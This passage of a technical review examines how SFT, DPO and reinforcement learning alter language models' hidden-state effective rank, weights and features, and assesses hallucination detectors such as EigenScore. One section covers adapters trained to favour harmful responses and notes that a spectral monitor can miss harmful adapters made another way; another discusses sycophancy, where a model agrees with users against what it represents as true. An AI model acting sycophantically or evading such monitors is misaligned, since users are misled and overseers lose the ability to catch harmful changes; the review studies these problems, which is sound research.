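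Their tuning experiment found larger effects. They divided each model into five segments and trained LoRA updates in selected segments, while keeping the total number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for the middle-layer settings they highlight:

| Model | Layers trained, by depth from the input | Accuracy | Accuracy with all layers trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
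| OLMo 2 7B | 20–40% | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 20–80% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 20–60% | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Training only the first fifth of the layers gave 0.22 in the 13B model and 0.25 in the 32B model. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for training all layers. In a finer test on ToxiGen, a toxic-language dataset, training the first tenth of the 13B model's layers gave an accuracy of 0.450, compared with 0.477 for the fifth tenth and 0.382 for the last.

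The gain for the 7B model is too large to attribute to the choice of test questions. The 3-point gains for the larger models are less certain, because Zhao and colleagues tried several settings and highlighted the best. The poor results from training only the last layers still show that the layers whose states change most during SFT are not the ones where training is most useful. The size of a change in hidden states is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

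Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They fine-tuned five models on five datasets, then restored small groups of layers to their pre-fine-tuning weights and measured how much the test loss rose. The loss tended to rise most when they restored layers whose hidden states had differed most from those of neighbouring layers before fine-tuning. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, these were layers 8 to 14 of 32, and the rank correlation between neighbour similarity and the loss after restoration was between −0.84 and −0.88.

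However, the models in this experiment had already been instruction-tuned. When Liu and colleagues used the base version of LLaMA-2-7B as a reference, the correlation was between −0.31 and 0.15. Their method may therefore predict where a chat model will change during further fine-tuning, but it doesn't predict which layers matter during a base model's first SFT.

### Two opposite profiles of effective rank

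*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* reports nearly the opposite pattern across layers from Zhao and colleagues. In all eight instruction-tuned models, effective rank and participation ratio are at their lower bound in the middle layers, where essentially all the variance lies in one direction, and rise in the final layers. Both measures are also high in the early layers of the five Qwen2.5 models, but in the two Llama models and Mistral-7B they start near the lower bound and rise only at the end.

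The two studies differ in almost every measurement choice:

| | Zhao and colleagues | *Latent Performance Profiling* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rows | One average per prompt | Every token, pooled across prompts |
| Centring | No | Yes |
| Prompts | Up to 1,000 per dataset, seven datasets | 100 from the Alpaca dataset |
| Models | OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B, base and SFT | Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned |
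| Middle layers | Highest effective rank | Lowest effective rank |
| Final layers | Falls | Rises |

Massive activations could explain the low values in the middle layers of the eight models, because they can dominate a matrix of pooled tokens even after centring.

But if OLMo 2 13B had equally dominant states, Zhao and colleagues should have found a low effective rank in its middle layers too. A first-token state of length 1,000 adds a vector of length 10 to the average of a 100-token prompt. Without centring, this shared vector would bring the effective rank close to 1 if the rest of the average had a length of around 1. They report a far higher plateau, so probably either massive activations are weaker in OLMo 2 13B or the calculation left out the tokens that carry them.

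The design of OLMo 2 could be one reason. It normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, while Llama-type models normalise the input instead. Normalising the output may limit how much a single block can lengthen a token's state. This hypothesis wouldn't account for Mistral-7B, which appears in both studies in slightly different versions. Zhao and colleagues describe their three-stage pattern as consistent, but their text gives effective-rank figures only for OLMo 2 13B.

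Another reason the final layers may differ is that massive activations may fade there. Variation among ordinary tokens would then make up more of the total variance, and the pooled, centred measure would rise. In the same model, the uncentred measure could fall at the same depth if the average state grows faster than the spread around it.

*Latent Performance Profiling* proposes that the curves arise because early layers expand the input, middle layers distil it into compact signals and final layers expand it again to produce predictions. A few extreme tokens could also produce the same curves. A direct test would compute effective rank at every layer of one model, such as Mistral-7B, for both kinds of matrix, with and without centring and with and without the first token. If the profile reversed when only the kind of matrix changed, the two studies would no longer conflict.

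### Prediction entropy by layer

Prediction entropy also varies with depth. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) decoded a next-token distribution from every layer of LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta. The 100 prompts came from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Each prompt contained a question and an answer, and the paper analysed only the answer tokens.

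Entropy was highest in the lower layers. In the higher layers it fluctuated much less for TruthfulQA than for the other two datasets, which Das and colleagues take as a sign that the model was overconfident in wrong predictions. But they also found that entropy changed at a higher rate in these layers for TruthfulQA, and concluded that the model kept revising its predictions. The two findings are compatible because the rate is relative to the previous layer's entropy. For example, a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 (50%) is a higher rate of change than a rise from 2.0 to 2.3 (15%).

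This comparison is between datasets and doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. TruthfulQA answers are mostly full sentences, while trivia answers tend to be names or dates. Ordinary words in a sentence are often easy to predict, so full-sentence answers could have low entropy without any overconfidence about facts.

Das and colleagues then used entropy to choose a layer for contrastive decoding, which favours tokens whose probability rises between a lower layer and the final one. For TruthfulQA, they chose the layer with the lowest entropy within a preset range and also extrapolated some token probabilities beyond the last layer. LLaMA-7B ranked the best answer first on 36.1% of the multiple-choice questions, up from 25.6%. Using a random layer gave 29.3%, and using the highest-entropy layer gave 30.2%. Layer entropy was therefore useful for this model, but the full method lowered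 LLaMA-33B's score from 31.7% to 29.9%.

More recently, Zhao and colleagues measured a related quantity, the accuracy of next-token predictions taken directly from each layer. In OLMo 2 32B, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers. Within the last 14, it rose above 0.60 on MMLU, then fell to 0.52 at the final layer. They conclude that the ability to do the task emerges late. But training fits the unembedding matrix to the final layer's states, so an intermediate state can contain the relevant information in a form that this matrix can't decode. For the same reason, high prediction entropy in a middle layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model hasn't yet determined its prediction.

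## How SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning change the measures

Li and colleagues tracked one model through post-training and found that its effective rank rose during SFT, rose further during DPO and fell during RLVR. This is the best evidence that different kinds of fine-tuning change effective rank in different directions, but it comes from a single pipeline. Other researchers have examined the weights or individual features, and some found large changes where summary measures barely changed. When these studies test behaviour, they mostly measure accuracy, a judge's preferences or compliance with harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about calibration or truthfulness.

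### Effective rank during SFT and DPO

Li and colleagues studied Tülu 3.1 8B, which starts from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. They reran the SFT and DPO stages with the published settings to collect intermediate checkpoints, and computed effective rank from centred last-token states in the last layer. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. Their main text gives the direction of each change but not its size.

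Li and colleagues call a rise in effective rank "entropy-seeking" and a fall "compression-seeking", terms from their work on pretraining. After an early collapse, effective rank grew during pretraining while the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. It later fell, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply. Li and colleagues extend this interpretation to post-training, where they associate growth with memorising particular examples and contraction with strengthening existing abilities. But accuracy on SciQ improved in both phases of pretraining, so a rising effective rank did not mean that the model was getting worse.

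The same paper also presents a simplified linear model that reproduces the growth and the later contraction. The contraction disappears if all tokens are equally common, or if the hidden dimension is at least as large as the vocabulary. The model minimises the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining and SFT, so it can't explain why DPO and RLVR would have opposite effects.

For SFT, they hypothesise that the hidden states spread out as the model memorises its instruction examples, which makes it less robust on other data. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 161,000 conversations. Checkpoints with more pretraining had lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations after fine-tuning. On AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions, they report in the text that the loss rose with more pretraining, but in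 the figure caption that performance levelled off.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH and another on AlpacaFarm. They then had a language model compare the two copies' answers to AlpacaEval prompts, which resemble AlpacaFarm. The Anthropic-HH copy won 14% of comparisons for the earlier checkpoints and 9% for the later ones, which had higher effective rank. They conclude that base models with very long pretraining are more sensitive to a mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the test.

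This experiment varied the length of pretraining and kept the SFT settings the same, so it doesn't show that the rise in effective rank during SFT harms robustness. Longer pretraining also changes much besides effective rank. The win rate is relative, so it would fall if the AlpacaFarm copy improved more than the Anthropic-HH copy, even if neither got worse.

For DPO, the explanation is an analogy with contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the scaled log-probability ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, the DPO loss can be rewritten as

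$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}},$$

which is a standard contrastive loss with one negative example. Earlier work on image models found that contrastive training makes representations more complex, and Li and colleagues expect the same from DPO.

The identity is exact, but it doesn't imply that DPO must spread out the hidden states. Contrastive training of image models usually compares the representations themselves, so pushing them apart lowers the loss directly. DPO instead compares the probabilities that the model and a reference model assign to whole responses. The model could lower that loss by moving its hidden states along a few existing directions, which might leave effective rank unchanged or reduce it.

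### RLVR and the number of attempts

To see what accompanies the fall in effective rank, Li and colleagues tested the model on AMC-23, a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem where $c$ of $N$ samples were correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

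and they drew 512 samples per problem. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat its post-DPO starting point at 16 attempts but lost to it at 256. An intermediate RLVR checkpoint also beat the final one at 256.

A made-up pair of models shows how this reversal can happen. Model A has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Model B solves the first problem half the time and the second never. With 16 attempts per problem, B solves 50% of the problems on average and A solves 28%. With 256 attempts, B still solves 50%, while A solves 99%. But B is more accurate for someone who asks only once, because it is right 25% of the time on a single attempt and A is right 2% of the time.

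Li and colleagues interpret their result to mean that RLVR strengthens rewarded solutions and makes the model explore less. They suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. But a model can lose diversity without any change in effective rank. Lowering the sampling temperature, which divides the output scores by a smaller number before the softmax, makes answers less varied without changing the hidden states for a given text. To separate the effect of effective rank from that of output diversity, researchers could match the models on prediction entropy and check whether effective rank still predicts success within 256 attempts.

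### One pipeline against nearly unchanged curves

Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Causes are also hard to separate because the three training stages differ in data and length as well as objective. RLVR might lower effective rank because of its objective, because it trains on mathematics problems, or because DPO had just raised it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Matsutani and colleagues with a similar contrast, in which reinforcement learning compressed models' reasoning trajectories and SFT expanded them. This supports the general pattern, but the study measured reasoning trajectories rather than last-token states.

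The rise during SFT also seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that base and SFT models have nearly identical curves. The results could both be right, because the lack of centring and the small final-layer values could hide a moderate rise in their plots. The choice of models could also explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues studied OLMo 2 and Mistral models, while Tülu 3.1 is based on Llama.

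Researchers could directly test how each training stage changes effective rank by computing both versions of it at every layer of the released OLMo 2 base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. To separate the effect of RLVR from the effect of applying it after SFT and DPO, they could also measure models such as MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which Xiaomi trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

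So far, the evidence supports only the claim that last-layer effective rank rose through SFT and DPO and fell through RLVR in one Llama-based pipeline. It isn't enough to infer how a model was trained from whether its effective rank rose or fell, or to treat a rise as a warning sign.

### Hidden states, weights and updates

Papers apply effective rank and related measures to state matrices, which depend on the input text, but also to weight matrices and to updates. An update $\Delta W$ is the difference between a weight matrix $W$ before and after fine-tuning. The measures can behave differently for each, as a layer with two inputs and two outputs shows:

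$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 2 and 1 before and after training, so the effective rank of the weights doesn't change. The update has rank 1, because its second row is the first multiplied by −0.5. If the inputs vary independently, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, the outputs have variances of 4 and 4 before training, and 16 and 1 afterwards. Their effective rank falls from 2 to 1.25, because training applied the larger singular value to the input that varies more.

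Hidden states can change even when the weights don't. In-context learning, for example, puts worked examples in the prompt, and the hidden states for the question change because the question's tokens attend to those examples. A difference between two hidden-state matrices therefore doesn't prove that training changed the model, and hidden states may differ even if the singular values of the weights are unchanged.

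### The singular values of the weights barely change

In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) compared the weights of 29 pairs of released models, where the second model in each pair was trained from the first, such as a base model and its SFT version or an SFT model and its DPO version. The models came from eight families and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they calculated the cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after training. The average similarity exceeded 0.9999 for every pair.

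They also report the largest shift in any singular value, as a percentage of the matrix's largest one, averaged over the matrices in a model:

| Transition | Number | Size of update relative to weights | Largest shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT from a base or earlier model | 11 | Up to 0.29 | Up to 8.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without a new SFT stage | 6 | 0.001 to 0.083 | Below 0.04% in four runs, 1.29% in another |
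| DPO or reinforcement learning after SFT | 12 | 0.0003 to 0.007 | Below 0.04% |

The shifts are a stricter test than the cosine, because the cosine depends mostly on the largest singular values and would stay at exactly 1 if every weight doubled. Even the shifts could miss changes in minor directions, since a shift of 0.04% of the largest singular value would change a singular value a thousand times smaller by 40%.

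Qi and colleagues then asked whether the small changes in singular values matter for performance. If a weight matrix has singular values $\sigma_i$ with output directions $u_i$ and input directions $v_i$, an update changes each singular value by approximately

$$\Delta\sigma_i\approx u_i^\top\,\Delta W\,v_i.$$

These numbers are the diagonal of the update written in terms of the original directions. The off-diagonal entries connect input directions to different output directions. If the matrix isn't square, the update also has a third part that involves directions outside the original set.

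Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part from every weight matrix and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 transitions where training had raised average accuracy by at least a point, accuracy stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception, a 1.5B model trained on outputs of the 671B model DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points. Without the diagonal part, it often kept changing its approach and never gave an answer, and its average use of the word "Wait" rose from 46 to 172 times per response.

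In most models the diagonal part is tiny, so removing it might do little harm simply because it is small. To check this, Qi and colleagues removed a random part of the same size. The comparison was informative in only two models. In an 8B Qwen model, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. In the 1.5B exception, removing the diagonal part did more harm than removing a random part. In the other models, both effects were within the noise of about three points.

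For these mathematics benchmarks, most of the gain comes from how the weights connect directions, and the singular values hardly reflect it. The study covers only weights, so it doesn't contradict the changes in hidden-state rank that Li and colleagues found.

The training stages after SFT usually changed the weights far less than SFT itself did, but the objective isn't necessarily the reason. Qi and colleagues include a 14B Qwen model that its developers trained separately with SFT and with reinforcement learning, under controlled conditions. The two updates were nearly identical in size and direction. Qi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm alone doesn't determine how the weights change, and that data and computation matter more. The contrast between SFT and RLVR in Tülu may therefore not come from the objective either.

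### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning makes sparse updates, changing only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. The changed parameters are spread over nearly all the weight matrices. Training only those parameters and freezing the rest gave the same test accuracy as full training and nearly the same weights. Runs with different random seeds, data or algorithms changed many of the same parameters, more than chance would predict.

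The updates were nevertheless nearly full-rank. A sparse update can have high rank, and a dense one can have low rank. Changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and nothing else alters only 0.02% of its parameters, yet the update has full rank. A LoRA update of rank 8 can change every entry, but only along eight directions. A full-rank update can also have a low effective rank, because it may use some directions much more than others.

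The share of unchanged parameters depends partly on how large a change must be to count. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If training moves a weight by less than half that amount, rounding can restore its old value, so it appears unchanged. Some of this sparsity may therefore reflect small updates and coarse rounding.

None of this makes the hidden states sparse, because a changed weight can affect every later layer, including the inputs to weights that did not change. The result suggests one reason why a model's general structure could remain after reinforcement learning, but it does not show which answers became more reliable.

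### Identifying the training objective from an adapter

The singular values of a LoRA update describe only what changed, so they can carry information that those of the full weights don't. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built 38 LoRA adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Ten "healthy" ones came from SFT on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH. Fourteen came from DPO with the preferences reversed, which trained the model to favour either harmful responses (eight adapters) or unhelpful ones (six). Paul made ten more without training, by converting activation-steering directions (vectors added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour) into LoRA weights.

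For each adapted layer, Paul computed the update's size, its effective rank and related measures, and how closely its main directions matched those of the average healthy adapter. A logistic regression on these features separated every pair of categories with an AUROC of 1.00. In a preliminary test on six adapters, effective rank and other measures of shape separated the two DPO objectives perfectly, while measures of size scored only 0.275.

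All the healthy adapters were trained with SFT, so comparing them with the DPO adapters can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the objective. The comparison between the two DPO objectives is fairer because the training settings were the same, but its test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random score would separate them perfectly in the expected direction one time in ten.

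A separate analysis of the full updates gives stronger evidence. The direction along which the DPO adapters varied most separated the two objectives perfectly and was almost uncorrelated with the number of training steps ($\rho=-0.06$). However, the DPO adapters all used the same random seed and settings, including 200 training examples each. If adapters with the same objective were also trained on the same examples, the direction may reflect those examples rather than the objective, and a new set of harmful examples might produce a different one. Repeating the experiment with several independent samples for each objective would show whether this is the case.

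The classifier did not transfer to adapters made by a different method. After training on healthy and DPO adapters, it gave every steering adapter a lower "drift" score than every DPO adapter, an AUROC of 0.00. Paul attributes this to the steering adapters adding a single direction at a fixed scale, while DPO builds up changes over many directions. A monitor trained on DPO adapters could therefore miss harmful ones from another source. The test was extreme, though, because the steering adapters made the model produce incoherent text. It doesn't show whether a classifier trained on DPO adapters would recognise harmful SFT or RLVR adapters.

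Paul also measured how often the models complied with 330 harmful requests. The average was 11.2% for healthy adapters, 26.6% for those trained to prefer harmful responses and 15.3% for those trained to prefer unhelpful ones. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. The correlation partly reflects differences between the three groups, and compliance with harmful requests does not measure factual accuracy. The unhelpful adapters also show that a clearly detectable change in the weights can come with little of the harm that a given test measures.

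### Feature changes behind similar hidden states

High similarity between hidden states can hide large changes in the features they activate. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task. The starting model was already instruction-tuned. Chopra compared its hidden states with those of each fine-tuned copy on the same text, then passed both through sparse autoencoders trained on the starting model. The table gives the average cosine similarity at the end of training for layers 7 and 22 of 26:

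| Task | Hidden states, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The tool-calling copy saw only 50 training examples, compared with 2,000 for the others, which may explain its smaller changes.

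Chopra describes the hidden states as highly stable, but at a cosine of 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by 28% of that length. A large shared average can also keep the cosine high. Suppose the average state has length 10 and each state lies a distance of 1 from it. If fine-tuning replaced every deviation from the average with an unrelated one of the same length, the cosine would still be about 0.99. Centred effective rank could also stay the same if the new deviations were just as spread out.

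The autoencoder may exaggerate the change. It sets a feature's activation to zero unless the feature's input exceeds a learned threshold. If two features have activations of 1.01 and a threshold of 1, a slight change in the hidden state could turn the activations into 1.03 and 0, and the cosine between the feature vectors before and after the change would be only 0.71. A useful control would be to take each original hidden state and add a random vector with the same length as the change fine-tuning made to it. If feature similarity fell as much as it did after SFT, the drop would reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity more than any reorganisation by SFT.

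*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested whether existing autoencoders can describe what fine-tuning adds. Prasanth K trained LoRA adapters of rank 4 to 32 for Gemma 2 9B, subtracted the original hidden states from the adapted ones, and passed the differences through autoencoders for the original model. The reconstruction errors were 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the differences, so predicting no difference would have been more accurate. New autoencoders trained on the differences had relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65.

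The comparison puts the original autoencoders at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct complete hidden states. They add a fixed vector to every output, which suits complete states but not differences between them. A fairer test would reconstruct the original and adapted states separately, then subtract one reconstruction from the other.

Prasanth K also compared the features of the new autoencoders with those of the original ones. On average, the closest match among 16,384 comparisons had a cosine of 0.071. The closest match for a random direction in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.07, so the new features are about as unrelated to the old ones as random directions are. The paper calls 0.071 slightly above the roughly zero expected by chance, but that baseline applies to a single comparison, not the best of 16,384. The low similarity could mean that the adapters use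 new directions, or that many of the new features stayed close to their random starting values during training.

### Rewriting and reweighting

Wang and colleagues studied the directions connected with repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and with sycophancy, in which it adopts a user's opinion. For each, they used a sparse classifier to select a few feed-forward neurons and then found the main directions of variation among them. Sycophancy is relevant to honesty because a model may agree with a user while internally representing something different as true.

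They trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of each behaviour, with SFT or DPO, and compared the resulting subspace with the original one. If the columns of $U_0$ and $U_1$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and each has $r$ columns, the overlap is

$$S=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i,j}\big(U_0^\top U_1\big)_{ij}^2.$$

It is 1 when the subspaces are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular, so it detects changes of direction that effective rank misses.

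Across the four combinations of behaviour and direction, the subspace's overlap with that of the original model averaged 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Applying DPO after SFT didn't restore the original subspace, and the overlap stayed between about 0.60 and 0.72. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the directions behind a behaviour, while reward-based training mostly reweights them by changing how often the model enters the subspace or how strongly the subspace affects its output.

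The difference in overlap is clear, but the experiment used DPO and not RLVR, so "reward-based" is too broad a description. Wang and colleagues also say that their measures of how often and how strongly the model uses the subspace depend on the behaviour and the estimation method. The evidence for rewriting under SFT is therefore firmer than the evidence for reweighting under DPO.

Another problem is that DPO may have changed the behaviour less than SFT did. Under DPO, the model trained towards more sycophancy and the model trained towards less differed by less than 0.04 on both of the paper's behavioural scores. Under SFT, they differed by 0.44 on one score and 0.32 on the other. For repetition, the gap was also below 0.04 under DPO, but it was 0.35 on one of the scores under SFT. A subspace can easily persist through training that barely moves the behaviour in the intended direction. To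 separate the effect of the objective from the size of the behavioural change, researchers would need to compare SFT and DPO checkpoints at which sycophancy had changed by the same amount.

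## Detecting one model's wrong answers

A wrong-answer detector gives each answer a score, and the user distrusts the answers that score highest. Reliability here means the correctness of individual answers. Among detectors that use the spread of hidden states, the best known sample several answers to a question and measure how much the answers' hidden states differ. They reach an AUROC of about 0.76 on short factual questions, but they can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Other detectors need only one answer, but the most accurate of these must be trained on labelled examples.

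### EigenScore

*INSIDE*, a 2024 paper, introduced EigenScore. The idea is that a model that knows an answer will give it consistently, while a model that is guessing will give different answers. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, computes it in four steps:

1. Sample $K=10$ answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
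2. Take the hidden state of each answer's last token at one layer, and stack the ten states as rows of a matrix with $D$ columns.
3. Subtract the average row from every row to get a matrix $X$, and compute $XX^\top/D$, which has 10 rows and 10 columns.
4. Add a small constant, $\alpha=0.001$, to each diagonal entry and take the logarithm of the determinant.

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so if $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$,

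$$\text{EigenScore}=\log\det\Big(\tfrac1D XX^\top+\alpha I_K\Big)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\Big(\frac{\lambda_i}{D}+\alpha\Big).$$

A high score means that the states are widely scattered, which is treated as a sign of a wrong answer. The constant is needed because ten centred rows span at most nine directions, so at least one eigenvalue is zero and its logarithm would otherwise be minus infinity.

### Effective-rank uncertainty

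In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replace the log-determinant with effective rank. Their matrix can hold states from several answers and layers, with one vector for each answer at each layer. They don't centre the matrix, and they use Roy and Vetterli's unsquared weights. They interpret the result as the "effective number of semantic categories" among the answers.

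A made-up example shows how similar the two scores are. Suppose $D$ is 4,096, identical answers have identical states, and different answers have perpendicular states of length 14.1. The table also includes discrete semantic entropy, which uses a separate language model to group answers by meaning and takes the entropy of each group's share of the answers.

| Ten sampled answers | EigenScore | Effective rank | Discrete semantic entropy |
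| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | −69.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | −64.6 | 1.75 | 0.33 |
| Five of one, five of another | −63.6 | 2 | 0.69 |
| All different | −33.9 | 10 | 2.30 |

All three scores rank the four cases in the same order, and AUROC depends only on order. A single answer that differs from the rest moves semantic entropy about halfway to its value for an even split, but moves the other two scores more than three quarters of the way.

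Wang and colleagues tested effective rank on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat and Mistral-7B, with ten answers per question and one state per answer from the middle layer. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The other baselines were P(False), which asks the model whether its own answer is false, and length-normalised entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens of an answer. These are the average AUROCs over the four datasets:

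| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | P(False) | Length-normalised entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.678 | 0.616 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.707 | 0.637 |

Effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but its average lead over EigenScore was never more than 0.006. For the 13B model on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.741 with 10 answers, 0.776 with 15 and 0.744 with 20. These differences are much larger than its lead over EigenScore, so the results don't show that effective rank is the better detector. It has a practical advantage over semantic entropy because it doesn't need a second model to compare meanings.

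Using the middle five layers instead of one made little difference, changing the average AUROC by −0.004, +0.004 and less than 0.001 in the three models. The useful information seems to come from comparing answers.

The way answers are labelled may overstate how well all the spread-based scores detect wrong answers. Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, is at least 0.5. If the reference is "Vesta", the reply "Vesta, the Roman goddess" has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.4 under the usual formula, so it would count as wrong. Wordy answers also tend to vary more between samples, so some of the "wrong" answers that these scores detect may be correct but wordy.

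### Repeated errors and reworded correct answers

If ten samples repeat the same false answer, all ten states are the same. Centring turns every row into zeros, so EigenScore takes its lowest possible value, $10\ln 0.001$, or −69.1. The effective rank is also at its minimum, 1. The false answer therefore gets the most reliable score possible on both measures.

A model's samples can easily all agree on a common misconception. If the model gives a false answer with probability 0.95, ten samples will all agree on it about 60% of the time, and if the probability is 0.99, about 90% of the time. The figures are the same for a correct answer, so the spread of the samples shows how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is true.

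Wang and colleagues give twelve examples, each with nine sampled answers and the model's main answer. They include both the repeated error and the opposite problem, a correct answer in varied wordings:

| Question | Answers | Correct | Effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First man sent into space | "yuri gagarin" every time | Yes | 1.00 |
| Whom Frick removed from the police force | "the corrupt" every time | No | 1.00 |
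| Whom the temple of Vesta was built for | "Vesta" or "the goddess vesta" | Yes | 1.71 |
| Thyroid hormone analogs used in human studies | Same two hormones, worded differently | No | 2.02 |
| Genes involved in the response to warfarin | Same two genes in either order, sometimes with a third | Yes | 2.03 |
| Symptoms of IFAP syndrome | Different lists of symptoms | No | 7.80 |

The answers about Vesta have one meaning but an effective rank of 1.71, so the score doesn't simply count semantic categories. A threshold low enough to flag the false answer about thyroid hormones might also flag the correct one about warfarin. No threshold could flag "the corrupt" without also flagging Gagarin. The AUROC across the twelve examples is 0.75, close to the averages in the full experiments. Because the examples were hand-picked, they can't show how common each problem is.

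The reported AUROCs do limit how common repeated errors can be. Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers that are the same in every sample. At best, these tie with right answers that are also the same in every sample, so even a detector that is perfect on everything else has

$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-\frac f2.$$

The average AUROC for effective rank was 0.765, so at most about 47% of the wrong answers can have been of this kind. For Mistral-7B on BioASQ, where the AUROC was 0.856, the limit is 29%. The true shares could be far lower.

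Temperature probably affects both problems. A low temperature makes the model repeat its most likely answer, and a high one makes even well-known answers vary. With Mistral-7B, the average AUROC of effective rank was 0.677 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.773 at 0.5, 0.777 at 1.0 and 0.644 at 2.0. P(False) did better at both extremes, perhaps because it evaluates an answer directly instead of relying on disagreement between answers.

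Semantic entropy did no better than effective rank on average, although it should handle rewording better because it can put "Vesta" and "the goddess vesta" in the same group. This suggests that rewording was not a major source of mistakes on these short answers. Rewording is likely to matter more in longer answers, since Aiersilan sampled continuations of up to 64 tokens and found that they were rarely identical. Grouping by meaning can't help when a model repeats the same error, because all the answers belong in the same group.

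Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem of repeated errors. They argue that hallucinations have four causes: false internal knowledge, missing knowledge or ability, excessive randomness, and failure to follow the context. They think uncertainty can often reveal the last three, but that false knowledge usually produces confident errors. They recommend combining their score with retrieval from outside sources and with knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model.

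This division of labour is reasonable, but it limits how much work the detector can save, because a user who looks up only the high-scoring answers will miss the repeated errors. The low-scoring answers need checking too. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that repeated errors may explain the inconsistent results of sampling methods, and cite work on these errors by Tan and colleagues (2025).

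### Local intrinsic dimension

Some measures need only one answer to each question. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) proposes one that describes the neighbourhood of a single hidden state.

The local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which nearby states spread out. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point brings in about four times as many neighbours, so the dimension is 2. If the number rises eightfold, the dimension is 3. A standard estimate uses the distances $T_1,\dots,T_k$ from a state to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

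$$\hat m=\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right)^{-1}.$$

For distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the estimate is 2.18, though real estimates need many more neighbours.

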